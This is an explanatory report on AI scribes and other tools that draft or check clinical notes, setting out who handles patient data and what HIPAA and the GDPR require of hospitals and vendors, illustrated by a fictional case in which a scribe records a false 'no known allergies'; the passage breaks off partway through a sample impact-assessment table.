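# AI Tools That Write or Check Clinical Notes: Duties under HIPAA, the GDPR and Medical Device Law, and Who Answers for Errors

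## What do these tools do, and who handles the patient's information?

Clinicians write a note after almost every consultation. It records what the patient reported, what the examination showed and what the clinician decided, and the next clinician to see the patient relies on it. Since about 2023, hospitals and clinics have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for part of this writing. The best-known product is the AI scribe, which records the consultation and drafts a note that the clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign. Americans often call this product an ambient scribe, and British health bodies call it ambient voice technology (AVT).

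This way of working creates two legal problems. A private conversation passes through the computers of companies the patient has probably never heard of, and a statement nobody made can end up in the medical record above a doctor's signature. Data protection law deals mainly with the first. Negligence law, professional rules and, for some products, medical device law deal with the second.

### Scribes, letter writers and note checkers

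An AI scribe transcribes speech. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, such products can also summarise the transcript to fit a template, attach standard clinical codes, write referral and patient letters, fill in fields of the health record, and suggest tasks such as a follow-up appointment. Some scribes are built into the record system, while others are separate apps from which the clinician must move the text into the record by hand, as *Beyond human ears* describes. Some work during the conversation and some only after it ends.

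Other tools start from text already in the record. They draft discharge summaries, care plans and letters, or summarize a long chart for a doctor meeting the patient for the first time. These tools don't record conversations, but any mistakes in the existing text carry over into what they write.

Note checkers read notes written by a person or another tool and flag missing, inconsistent or uncoded information. They look for gaps such as a new drug mentioned without a dose.

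One product often does several of these jobs. Microsoft says its scribe, Dragon Copilot, also summarises notes, drafts referral letters and after-visit summaries, and captures more than a dozen types of medical order from the conversation. Users can also make a tool do more by typing instructions. NHS England wants suppliers to build in safeguards against users telling a scribe to suggest diagnoses or find what a consultation left out, especially where the supplier has not registered the product as a medical device. A name like "scribe" therefore doesn't reliably show which rules apply, and a hospital's lawyers need to know which functions its staff can switch on.

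### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked physicians in January and February which AI tools they had brought into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Thirty per cent used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to summarise charts, more than double the share two years earlier. The association's headline figure of 81% is less useful here because it covers all types of AI and includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

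Figures for hospitals are higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 American hospitals using Epic, the country's largest record system, had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one, so the figure probably overstates use on the wards. Epic's customers are also not typical. A 2024 survey of 2,174 acute care hospitals, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, found that 31.5% had generative AI of any kind in their record system.

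Estimates of how many British general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes differ widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using them in August 2025. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs were using them. Growth may account for some of the gap. But both were online surveys, and GPs who use scribes have more reason to answer questions about them, so neither figure is very reliable to the nearest ten percentage points.

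Derksen and colleagues also asked how GPs got their scribe, which matters more for accountability because the organisation that may have to answer for a tool has not always chosen it. Among current users, 63% named a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% had a scribe that their practice had commissioned.

### One visit, step by step

Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, described her routine in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). She asks the patient's permission, starts an app on her personal smartphone and puts the phone on the desk. The app uploads the conversation to a cloud service, where software transcribes it and a language model turns the transcript into a note. The table follows a visit like this to its end. "Vendor" means the company that supplies the tool.

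| Step | What happens | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | An app captures the conversation | The clinician's device at most briefly, then the vendor's cloud |
| Transcription | Speech recognition turns the audio into text and separates the speakers | The vendor and its cloud host, sometimes also a specialist speech company |
| Drafting | A language model turns the transcript into a note | The vendor and whoever hosts the model |
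| Editing | The clinician corrects the draft | The vendor, and the hospital too if the tool sits inside its record system |
| Signature | The clinician files the note under their own name | The hospital has the note; the vendor may still have the audio, transcript and draft |
| Storage | The note stays in the patient's record | The hospital, or a company that runs the record system for it |
| Deletion | The vendor erases its copies on a schedule | The hospital alone, once the vendor has finished |

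A vendor rarely handles the patient's information alone. Tandem Health, a scribe vendor, publishes a list for its customers, *Sub-Processors*, that names Microsoft Azure as the supplier of both its cloud infrastructure and its AI models. Corti, which sells speech and documentation software to healthcare developers, uses Azure to host its American service and a separate firm, Speechmatics in Ireland, for some speech recognition. A hospital that signs one contract may therefore have three or four companies handling the same conversation. According to *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025), vendors of the earliest scribes typically also sent the recording, transcript and note to an outside company for human review before the doctor saw anything. Newer versions skip that step, so the treating clinician is the first person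 to read the note.

The errors that reader has to catch can be subtle. One of Gordon's patients had metastatic cancer and did not accept the diagnosis, despite several conversations with his doctors. The scribe's draft stated that he had been misdiagnosed, which reflected what he believed but was false.

When a clinician signs the draft, it becomes their own statement, and vendors write their contracts to reflect this. Microsoft's licence terms for Dragon Copilot require the customer, usually a hospital or practice, to ensure that an authorised professional reviews all output for accuracy and completeness, takes clinical responsibility for it and signs it in their own name. Under the same terms, the customer is also responsible for obtaining any consent that the recording requires.

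Outsiders find deletion the hardest step to verify. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives a retention period of up to 90 days for audio and transcripts, and 180 days for dictation used to adapt the product to a particular speaker's voice. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives two answers that are hard to reconcile: that the company does not retain audio after processing, so nurses cannot play it back, and that it retains audio for up to 90 days. A hospital that wants to know whether a recording still exists should get the answer in its contract.

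Deleting the audio completely may still leave other records of the encounter. In *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, the law firm Foley & Lardner lists audio files, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs among the records a single encounter can produce, and advises organisations to work out who controls each of them.

### The penicillin case

Later sections return to the following fictional case. A hospital buys an AI scribe from a vendor, whose language model runs on another company's cloud. During a consultation, a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin, but the scribe's draft contains the line "no known allergies". The doctor skims the draft and signs it. Later, a colleague who has only the record to go on prescribes penicillin.

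This scenario is realistic. Gordon reports that scribes are known for confusing "I do" with "I do not". According to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026), Healthwatch England began its research on scribes after patients raised concerns about errors in their medical records. How often such errors happen, and how often clinicians catch them, is discussed later.

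The speech recognition may have missed or garbled the word "penicillin", in which case the transcript is wrong too. Or the transcript may be right, and the language model may have dropped the allergy and filled an empty heading with a stock phrase. Researchers call missing content an omission and unsupported content a hallucination. This draft has both, since it leaves out the allergy and states that there is none. The false statement is more dangerous than the omission, because a blank field might have prompted the colleague to ask the patient, while "no known allergies" suggests that the doctor had already asked.

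The other kinds of tool could spread the error or stop it. A program that writes discharge letters from the record would probably copy the line. Eileen Kim, a clinical informatics specialist whom Gordon interviewed, worries that a hurried doctor will let an error into the chart and another AI tool will then pass it on. A note checker might flag the error if an older entry in the record listed the allergy. But if the patient had mentioned the allergy for the first time that day, a checker that reads only the record would have nothing to compare the note with.

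### The legal vocabulary

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main American federal law on the privacy of medical information. It binds *covered entities*, which are health plans, clearinghouses that process claims data, and most doctors and hospitals. It also binds their *business associates*, the contractors that handle patient information for them. The information HIPAA protects is called *protected health information*, or PHI. In an imagined visit much like this one, Gerke and Simon classify the doctor as a covered entity and the scribe company as likely a business associate, because it records and transcribes for the doctor. The patient's remark about penicillin is PHI as soon as the app captures it. HIPAA requires a contract between a covered entity and its business associate, called a business associate agreement, or BAA.

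The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all kinds of personal data, with stricter rules for health data. The United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Under both laws, a *controller* decides why and how to use the data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. Tandem Health lists Azure as a sub-processor, which is a processor engaged by another processor. NHS England expects the health organisation to be the controller when a scribe supports a patient's own care. It also warns that a supplier that decides a significant part of why and how the data is used may become a joint controller, jointly responsible for compliance.

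HIPAA's test for a "covered entity" differs from the GDPR's test for a "controller", although the hospital in the penicillin case is both, and the vendor is both a business associate and a processor. Covered entity status depends on the kind of organisation it is, whereas controller status depends on the decisions the organisation makes. A vendor's position under the GDPR can therefore change when it starts using recordings for its own purposes.

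Software can count as a *medical device* if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. NHS England explains that in Britain this intended purpose is judged from the manufacturer's instructions, labelling and promotional material. Vendors have an interest in keeping their products outside the definition, and *Use cases* (2025) for Dragon Copilot includes a disclaimer that Microsoft's products are not medical devices.

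### Three meanings of "accountable"

Accountability for an AI-written note can mean any of three things. *Legal liability* is a party's obligation to pay compensation or provide another remedy when a court finds that it wronged someone. *Professional responsibility* is a clinician's duty to meet the profession's standards, which a body such as an American state medical board or Britain's General Medical Council can enforce by acting against the clinician's licence. A *regulatory duty* is an obligation that legislation places on an organisation or person, such as the GDPR's requirement to assess high-risk uses of data in advance. A public authority enforces it whether or not any patient sues.

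One of these can arise without the others. Suppose a pharmacist asks the patient about allergies and stops the prescription. Nobody is injured, so a negligence claim would almost certainly fail. The doctor has still signed a false record, which is a professional matter. If the hospital introduced the scribe without the legally required risk assessment, it was also in breach before the patient arrived.

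They can also fall on different parties when the patient is harmed. NHS England's information governance guidance makes the user of the scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. Its adoption guidance describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted" and warns that a negligence claim may fall on the NHS trust or primary care provider, which cannot delegate its duty of care. The doctor in the penicillin case could therefore answer to the professional regulator for the signature while the hospital pays the damages, and the hospital might then try to recover some of that money from the vendor.

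## What does HIPAA require of a hospital and its AI vendor?

HIPAA lets the hospital in the penicillin case send the patient's conversation to its scribe vendor without the patient's written permission, but the hospital and every company that handles the conversation then have duties concerning contracts, security and reporting leaks. These duties come from regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote under the statute. HHS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2013) collects the regulations in one document. Most of the duties are in Part 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR Part 164), and Part 160 contains the penalties and some definitions.

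### Why the patient need not sign anything

Under section 164.506 of the HIPAA rules, a hospital does not need a patient's signed permission, called an *authorisation*, to use or disclose PHI for its own treatment, payment or health care operations. Section 164.501, as reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, defines treatment as the "provision, coordination, or management of health care and related services" by health care providers. The definition does not mention notes, but drafting one fits comfortably within it because a doctor can hardly manage a patient's care without recording it.

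Some documentation tools serve a purpose other than treatment. A note checker that audits last month's charts for gaps would fall under health care operations, which include quality assessment and general administration. Software that suggests billing codes serves payment. Section 164.506 permits the hospital to share information for treatment, payment or health care operations, but the purpose affects how much the hospital may send.

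The vendor does not treat patients, but it may receive the conversation because it works for the hospital, so the hospital's purpose determines whether the sharing is allowed. This reasoning does not apply when the vendor wants the recording for its own use, such as training its next model. A later section covers that case.

Psychotherapy notes and substance use treatment records are subject to stricter rules. Psychotherapy notes are a therapist's notes analysing a counselling session, kept apart from the medical record, and section 164.508 requires an authorisation for most disclosures of them. An ordinary progress note about a therapy visit does not count. Records from substance use treatment programmes fall under separate federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2. State laws on recording conversations also apply and may require a consent that HIPAA does not.

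### The contract with the vendor

The scribe vendor is a business associate because of what it does, whether or not it has signed anything. Section 164.502(e) lets the hospital share PHI with the vendor only after getting "satisfactory assurance" that the vendor will protect it. Under section 164.504(e), that assurance must take the form of a written contract, the BAA. The contract must:

- state which uses and disclosures of PHI the vendor may make, and forbid all others except those the law requires;
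- commit the vendor to appropriate safeguards, including compliance with the Security Rule for electronic information;
- oblige the vendor to report any use the contract does not allow, including breaches;
- bind the vendor's subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- make the vendor help when patients exercise their rights to see their information, correct it or learn who received it;
- open the vendor's relevant books and practices to HHS;
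- require the vendor to return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible;
- allow the hospital to end the contract if the vendor violates a material term.

The BAA cannot permit the vendor to use or disclose PHI in ways that the Privacy Rule would forbid for the hospital, with narrow exceptions, mostly for the vendor's own administration. The vendor's duty to return or destroy PHI arises only when the contract ends, so a hospital that wants each recording deleted within days of the visit has to negotiate for that.

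HIPAA does not require the vendor to promise accurate notes, carry insurance or compensate the hospital for a breach, and it does not give the hospital a right to inspect the vendor's systems. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) suggests adding audit rights, more detailed definitions of permitted uses and restrictions on training models with PHI to the contract. Whether a vendor agrees to such terms depends on the customer's bargaining power, and a small practice buying a scribe through an app store probably has little.

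The law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that it has seen vendor contracts with no compliant BAA, and others that fail to define permitted uses or that permit uses HIPAA forbids. It has also seen disclaimers so broad that they essentially remove the vendor's liability to its customer. Such a disclaimer does not necessarily violate HIPAA, and it does not protect the vendor from the government, but it can leave the hospital paying for a leak it did not cause.

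### Down the chain to the model host

The hospital needs a contract with the scribe vendor but not with the vendor's subcontractors. Under section 164.502(e), the vendor must obtain the same kind of assurance from each subcontractor that handles PHI for it. Those subcontractors are business associates too, and they must do the same with any company they bring in. In the penicillin case, the hospital signs with the scribe vendor, and the vendor signs with the cloud company that runs the language model. If the vendor also sends audio to a speech recognition firm, it needs a contract with that firm.

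Whether a company needs a business associate agreement (BAA) depends on whether it receives patient data. Suppose the vendor downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run, and installs it on its own servers. The model's developer never receives the conversation, so it is not a business associate, even though its model wrote the note. If the vendor instead sends transcripts to the developer's cloud service, the developer needs a BAA. Under HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, a storage company needs one even if it holds only encrypted files and has no key.

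Under section 164.504(e), a hospital that knows its vendor is persistently violating the BAA must take reasonable steps to stop the violations and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. The vendor has the same duty towards its subcontractors, which HIPAA does not require the hospital to supervise. A hospital would therefore be wise to ask, before signing, who the subcontractors are and which of them can read the transcripts.

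### How much information the tool may have

Under the *minimum necessary* rule in section 164.502(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a covered entity or business associate must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. Section 164.514(d) bars an organisation from using or disclosing a patient's entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

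The rule exempts disclosures *to* a health care provider for treatment and requests *by* a provider for treatment. It does not exempt everything clinical, though people in hospitals sometimes assume it does. The exception covers a doctor who sends a full chart to a specialist. A hospital that sends the same chart to a scribe vendor has a weaker claim to the exception, because the vendor is not a health care provider. The hospital could argue that the doctor is requesting the information and the software merely fetches it, but it is safer to assume that the rule applies.

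For an AI scribe, this means limiting access to the information the draft needs. Access to allergy and medication lists is easy to justify when the tool is writing up a sore throat, but access to twenty years of psychiatric letters would be harder to justify. Access to the whole chart is easier to justify for a tool whose purpose is to summarise it. Recordings are harder to limit, because nobody can know in advance what the patient will mention, and the microphone also picks up what an accompanying relative says about their own health. Reasonable efforts here might amount to little more than providing a pause button and relying on the doctor to use it.

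Limiting the data a scribe receives to protect privacy can make its errors harder to catch. If the hospital in the penicillin case had blocked the scribe from the existing allergy list to share less data, it would have removed one chance of catching the contradiction. The minimum necessary rule does not require blocking the list, since checking allergies is an easy purpose to defend, but a cautious privacy officer could still do so.

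### The Security Rule

The recording, the transcript, the draft and the signed note are all electronic PHI (ePHI), and the Security Rule applies to them wherever they are. The rule binds the vendor directly, as well as the hospital. According to Morgan Lewis, Paula Stannard, the director of the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), told the summit in April 2026 that organisations should apply the rule to AI as they would to any other technology. OCR said the main risks include data leakage, data poisoning (someone corrupting the data a model learns from) and the exposure of PHI where no BAA exists.

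The first duty is a risk analysis. Section 164.308(a)(1) requires an organisation to make an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its ePHI, and then to take measures that reduce those risks to a reasonable level. Foley & Lardner advises that organisations must update this analysis when they introduce an AI scribe. A useful analysis would cover whether the app leaves audio on a doctor's personal phone, how the audio is uploaded, which vendor employees can open a transcript, and what happens in the clinic when the service goes down.

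The rule then sets out three groups of safeguards. Administrative safeguards, in section 164.308, include staff training, control over who has access, and plans for security incidents and system failures. Physical safeguards, in section 164.310, protect buildings, workstations and devices. Technical safeguards, in section 164.312, include a unique login for each user, activity logs, identity checks and protection of data in transit.

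Organisations have some freedom in how they meet these standards. The current rule labels some measures "required" and others, including encryption, "addressable". An organisation must encrypt if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If it decides that encryption is not, it must record why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. For a scribe that sends consultations across the internet, it is hard to imagine a good reason not to encrypt.

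### When information leaks

Under section 164.402, a *breach* is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises its security or privacy. HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the PHI was compromised. Its assessment must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

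The notification duties apply to *unsecured* PHI, which broadly means PHI that the organisation has not encrypted or destroyed to HHS's standard. The organisation must always give notice without unreasonable delay, and the periods in the table are the maximum allowed.

| Who gives notice | To whom | Latest time | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The hospital | 60 days after the vendor discovers the breach | 164.410 |
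| Hospital | Each affected patient | 60 days after the hospital discovers it | 164.404 |
| Hospital | News media, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state | 60 days after the hospital discovers it | 164.406 |
| Hospital | HHS, if the breach affects 500 people or more | At the same time as the patients | 164.408 |
| Hospital | HHS, if the breach affects fewer than 500 people | 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery | 164.408 |

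These periods can add up. If the vendor is an independent contractor, the hospital's 60 days normally start when the vendor reports the breach, so a patient might not be told until almost 120 days after the vendor discovered it. A breach at the cloud host could add another 60 days. If the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, which depends largely on how much control the hospital has over its work, the vendor's discovery counts as the hospital's and only one 60-day period applies. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* suggests that the parties consider a stricter deadline for the vendor, and a hospital has good reason to seek one.

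Foley & Lardner warns that a scribe could also cause a breach without any hacker, if a transcription error or a mix-up of patients puts one person's PHI in another person's chart. Whether the hospital must notify anyone depends largely on who sees the information. If a colleague opens the wrong note in good faith, notices the mistake and goes no further, one of the exceptions in section 164.402 probably applies. If the other patient reads the note on the hospital's website, the hospital will probably have to notify the person the note describes.

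### Pasting a note into a consumer chatbot

Suppose the doctor in the penicillin case finds the scribe's draft too long, pastes it into a free chatbot on a personal account, asks for a shorter version and copies the answer back into the record. This is legally quite different from using the hospital's scribe, even though doctors use the scribe for the same sort of task and both products might run on the same language model.

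The doctor has disclosed PHI to the chatbot company by pressing enter. That company is now processing the information for the hospital without a BAA, so the disclosure violates section 164.502(e). Section 164.506 permits the hospital to use PHI for treatment, but the hospital still needs a BAA with a company that handles PHI on its behalf. Without one, the hospital also lacks contractual protections such as limits on reuse and a duty to report leaks.

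Deleting the patient's name would not necessarily make the note unidentifiable under HIPAA's own test, because the note contains other identifying details, such as dates. Deleting the conversation afterwards does not undo the disclosure, but it does affect the breach assessment that follows. The hospital must presume a breach and work through the four factors, and a full clinical note has gone to a company with no contractual duty to protect it. Reliable confirmation that the company erased the note and that nobody read it might support a finding of low probability that the information was compromised. However, section 164.414 puts the burden of proof on the hospital, and a consumer help desk may not provide that confirmation.

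The hospital might never learn of the incident. Under section 164.404, the time limit for notifying affected patients starts when someone in the workforce other than the person who committed the breach knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Once the hospital knows, section 164.530(e) requires it to apply appropriate sanctions to staff who broke its privacy rules. A doctor in solo practice is usually the covered entity personally and has no employer to share responsibility with.

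It is less clear whether the chatbot company has also violated HIPAA, because it may not know that it holds PHI. Some AI companies sell separate versions for healthcare organisations and will sign a BAA for those. If a hospital offers its staff such a version, they will be much less tempted to use the free one. But organisations often do little to oversee AI use. *AI Meets HIPAA Security*, by the American law firm Bradley, cites a survey by the health technology association HIMSS in which nearly half of organisations had no approval process for AI and only 31% were actively monitoring their AI systems.

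### Two revisions of the rules

HHS last revised the Security Rule in 2013. In January 2025 it proposed a much more detailed version, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), citing the growth in cyberattacks and uneven compliance with the existing rule. According to Bradley, the proposal would require organisations to keep an inventory of their technology that identifies any AI tools interacting with ePHI. Their risk analysis would have to cover the type and amount of data each tool can access, how the tool uses or discloses those data, and who receives its output. They would also have to monitor for known vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

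In the proposal, HHS also took the position that the Security Rule governs ePHI in AI training data and in the algorithms that regulated organisations develop or use. The proposal would also require a hospital to obtain written verification of its vendor's security controls. At present the hospital can rely on the vendor's promise in the BAA.

None of this is binding yet. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that HHS has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The firm suspects HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) also describes a final rule in some form as likely, despite strong industry opposition. A hospital buying a scribe now would lose little by starting the AI inventory anyway, because it needs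 to know which AI tools it has before it can analyse their risks.

HHS has finished its other revision, which amends the Privacy Rule. It proposed the changes in January 2021, sent the final version to the White House budget office on 4 April 2026 and published it on 19 November 2026. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027 in its report *Department of Health and Human Services*. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026).

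The amendments mainly concern patients' access to their records and the coordination of care. A covered entity will have 15 calendar days to answer a patient's request for records, down from 30, with one possible extension of 30 days (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Organisations also get extra time to amend qualifying BAAs. A hospital that uses an AI scribe will therefore have less time to find whatever the patient is entitled to see, some of which the vendor may hold. A later section considers whether patients are entitled to the recording.

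### Who enforces HIPAA

OCR investigates complaints and breach reports, and can also audit organisations that nobody has complained about. Many cases end with the organisation correcting the problem or agreeing to a settlement. OCR has been running an enforcement initiative against organisations that never completed a proper risk analysis, and Morgan Lewis reports that OCR will now also pursue those that fail to complete a detailed risk management plan. A hospital that identified the risks of its AI scribe but did nothing about them is therefore more likely to face enforcement than before.

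If OCR imposes a fine, the amount depends on the organisation's state of mind. Section 160.404 has four tiers, and HHS's 2013 text gives these amounts for each violation:

- $100 to $50,000 if the organisation did not know of the violation and could not reasonably have known;
- $1,000 to $50,000 if it had reasonable cause, which covers failings short of wilful neglect;
- $10,000 to $50,000 for wilful neglect that it corrected within 30 days;
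- at least $50,000 for wilful neglect that it did not correct in that time.

The text capped total penalties at $1.5 million a year for violations of the same provision. HHS adjusts the amounts for inflation, so current figures are higher, although in 2019 it announced lower annual caps for the three less serious tiers. State attorneys general can also bring civil cases, and the Department of Justice can prosecute people who knowingly obtain or disclose PHI in violation of HIPAA.

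The vendor can face these penalties itself. The Privacy Rule originally applied only to covered entities, as HHS's *Business Associates* explains, and a hospital had to rely on its contract for a remedy against a careless contractor. Congress changed this in 2009, and HHS put the change into its regulations in 2013. OCR can now penalise a vendor directly for using PHI in ways the BAA does not allow, or for failing to comply with the Security Rule, report a breach to the hospital, or sign contracts with its own subcontractors. The hospital is also liable under section 160.402(c) for violations by a vendor that was acting as its agent.

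Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held this in *Acara v. Banks* in 2006, and other federal courts agree. A patient can complain to OCR, normally within 180 days of learning of the violation, but any fine goes to the government. In 2009 Congress told HHS to write a rule within three years for sharing penalties with the people harmed. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that HHS now plans to propose one in November 2027. Patients who want compensation must therefore rely on other law, usually state law. Some state courts let them cite HIPAA as evidence of how a careful organisation would have behaved.

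### What HIPAA leaves out

HIPAA does not cover everyone who might record a consultation. A doctor who never sends bills or other standard transactions electronically may not be a covered entity. A patient who records the visit with their own app is outside the rules, and so is the app's maker if it works only for the patient. HHS does not certify products as HIPAA-compliant, so when a vendor uses that term, it is the vendor's own description.

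HIPAA's largest gap is that no provision requires an AI-drafted note to be accurate, or requires the clinician to read it before signing. The Security Rule protects the "integrity" of ePHI, but section 164.304 defines integrity as the property that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authorisation. The error in the penicillin case falls outside that definition, because the line "no known allergies" was false when the model produced it and an authorised doctor put it into the record. An impeccable BAA, strong encryption and a thorough risk analysis would not have made the note any less dangerous. Sending an accurate note to the wrong patient is more likely to violate HIPAA than putting a false note in the right patient's chart.

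HIPAA deals with errors mainly through the patient. Section 164.526 gives patients the right to ask a covered entity to amend information that is wrong or incomplete. The hospital has 60 days to act, with one extension of up to 30 days, and it can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete. If it refuses, the patient can add a statement of disagreement. If it accepts the correction, it must make reasonable efforts to tell anyone it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. This process only works if the patient reads the note and spots the mistake. In the penicillin case, the patient would have to do so before the colleague writes the prescription.

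## What does the GDPR require, and how does it differ from HIPAA?

If the hospital in the penicillin case is in Dublin or Leeds, the GDPR requires it to keep the patient's records accurate as well as confidential. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. HIPAA has very few rules on accuracy or automated decisions. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whether or not it provides or pays for health care.

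The Dublin hospital is subject to the EU's GDPR and the Leeds hospital to the UK GDPR. The two laws were nearly identical until the UK Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. A hospital that complies with one would still need few changes to comply with the other.

### Who decides and who follows instructions

The hospital is the controller and the vendor its processor, and Article 28 requires a written contract between them. Much of this contract resembles a HIPAA business associate agreement, covering security, confidentiality, help with patients' requests and the return or deletion of data at the end. But Article 28 also requires the vendor to get the hospital's authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor and to allow the hospital to audit it, both of which HIPAA leaves to negotiation. If a subcontractor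 fails in its data protection duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the hospital.

That last rule is useful because the chain of suppliers can be long. Accurx, a British company that sells software to GP practices, offers a scribe that runs on Tandem Health's technology. According to Accurx's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template*, the practice is the controller, Accurx the processor and Tandem a sub-processor. Tandem uses Microsoft's cloud. A practice can take a complaint about any of these companies to Accurx, with which it signed its contract.

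The controller is supposed to instruct the processor, but the vendor usually sells a finished product with most of the choices already made. Accurx, for example, deletes audio once it has transcribed it and keeps transcripts and draft notes for 30 days. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its 2020 guidelines on controllers and processors that a processor may choose technical details such as the software. The controller must decide the essentials, including whose data to use, who may see them and how long to keep them. The vendor can therefore propose 30 days, but the hospital has to consider that period and adopt it as its own instruction.

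In September 2025, a data protection officer reviewed the Accurx scribe for GP practices in Surrey. The *GP Practice Data Protection Officer Advice Note* from Surrey Heartlands ICB, the local NHS body, found the data processing deed satisfactory. However, the deed left the services and their duration to a separate contract, which nobody had given the officer. The note told practices to check that the contract specified both and did not contradict the deed.

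Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a vendor that uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its next model, becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. It then needs its own legal basis and must tell patients how it uses their data.

If a GP installs an AI scribe on a colleague's recommendation, the practice normally remains the controller for what the GP does while treating patients, even if it never chose the app. The practice may therefore have a processor without the contract that Article 28 requires, and may find out only when a patient complains.

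### Two legal bases, usually without consent

The hospital needs two justifications for recording the patient. Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for using any personal data and lists six, including consent, a contract, a legal obligation and a task in the public interest. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in 2023, in a case about a German medical service (C-667/21), that an organisation relying on the health care exception in Article 9 must also satisfy Article 6.

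For a scribe that supports a patient's own care, NHS England thinks the most likely legal bases are public task, under Article 6(1)(e), and the provision of health care, under Article 9(2)(h). A private clinic usually cannot claim a public task, but it may be able to rely on its contract with the patient, a legal duty to keep records or its legitimate interests, together with the same health care exception. That exception applies only if someone bound by professional secrecy handles the data or takes responsibility for them.

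Consent is a poor legal basis for clinical notes under the GDPR because it must be freely given, and a patient who is ill and has waited months for an appointment may not feel free to refuse. Patients can also withdraw consent at any time, and the hospital would then have to find another legal basis for keeping a note that it needs for safe treatment. Health bodies therefore usually rely on the provision of care as their legal basis and give patients a choice in other ways. Where the basis is public task, patients have a right to object under Article 21. The next section covers whether confidentiality or recording laws separately require the patient's agreement.

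The 2025 Act added another lawful basis to the UK GDPR, called recognised legitimate interests, which covers purposes such as emergencies and safeguarding but not routine note-taking. Within the EU, Article 9(4) lets countries add their own conditions for health data, so approval in one country may not be enough in another. France, for instance, requires companies that host health data to hold a special certificate.

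### What the hospital tells patients

Article 13 of the GDPR requires the hospital to give patients certain information when it collects their data, including the purpose and legal basis, who will receive the data, how long the hospital will keep them and what rights patients have. HIPAA also requires a privacy notice, but the notice can describe treatment and operations in general terms and need not mention a scribe.

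NHS England wants clinicians to tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session, as well as through the privacy notice and any waiting room posters. It expects that clinicians may not have to repeat this every time once patients are familiar with the technology.

A hospital should check any standard wording for patients against its own product. In NHS England's script, the clinician promises to delete the recording after checking the notes. This would be wrong for Accurx, which deletes the audio as soon as it has transcribed it. An assessment by Tandem Health (2025) describes deletion within five minutes of processing, so the script would probably be wrong for that product too. Patients may welcome the faster deletion, but a doctor who is unsure what the patient said cannot play the recording back.

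### A short DPIA for a scribe

The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Article 35 before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. NHS England's *AI enabled ambient scribing products template DPIA* says a DPIA is highly likely to be a legal requirement for scribes because they usually process health data on a large scale and evaluate personal matters automatically, and because the public does not yet understand the technology well.

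A DPIA resembles HIPAA's risk analysis but looks beyond information security to the risks to people, including the risk that a false note leads to the wrong treatment. It must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures against them. For the hospital in the penicillin case, a very short one might look like this:

| Part | The hospital's entry |
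|---|---|
| Description | The scribe records outpatient visits and drafts notes. The vendor deletes audio after signature and drafts after 30 days. The hospital keeps a small sample of recordings longer, for audit. |
| Legal basis | Public task; provision of health care. |
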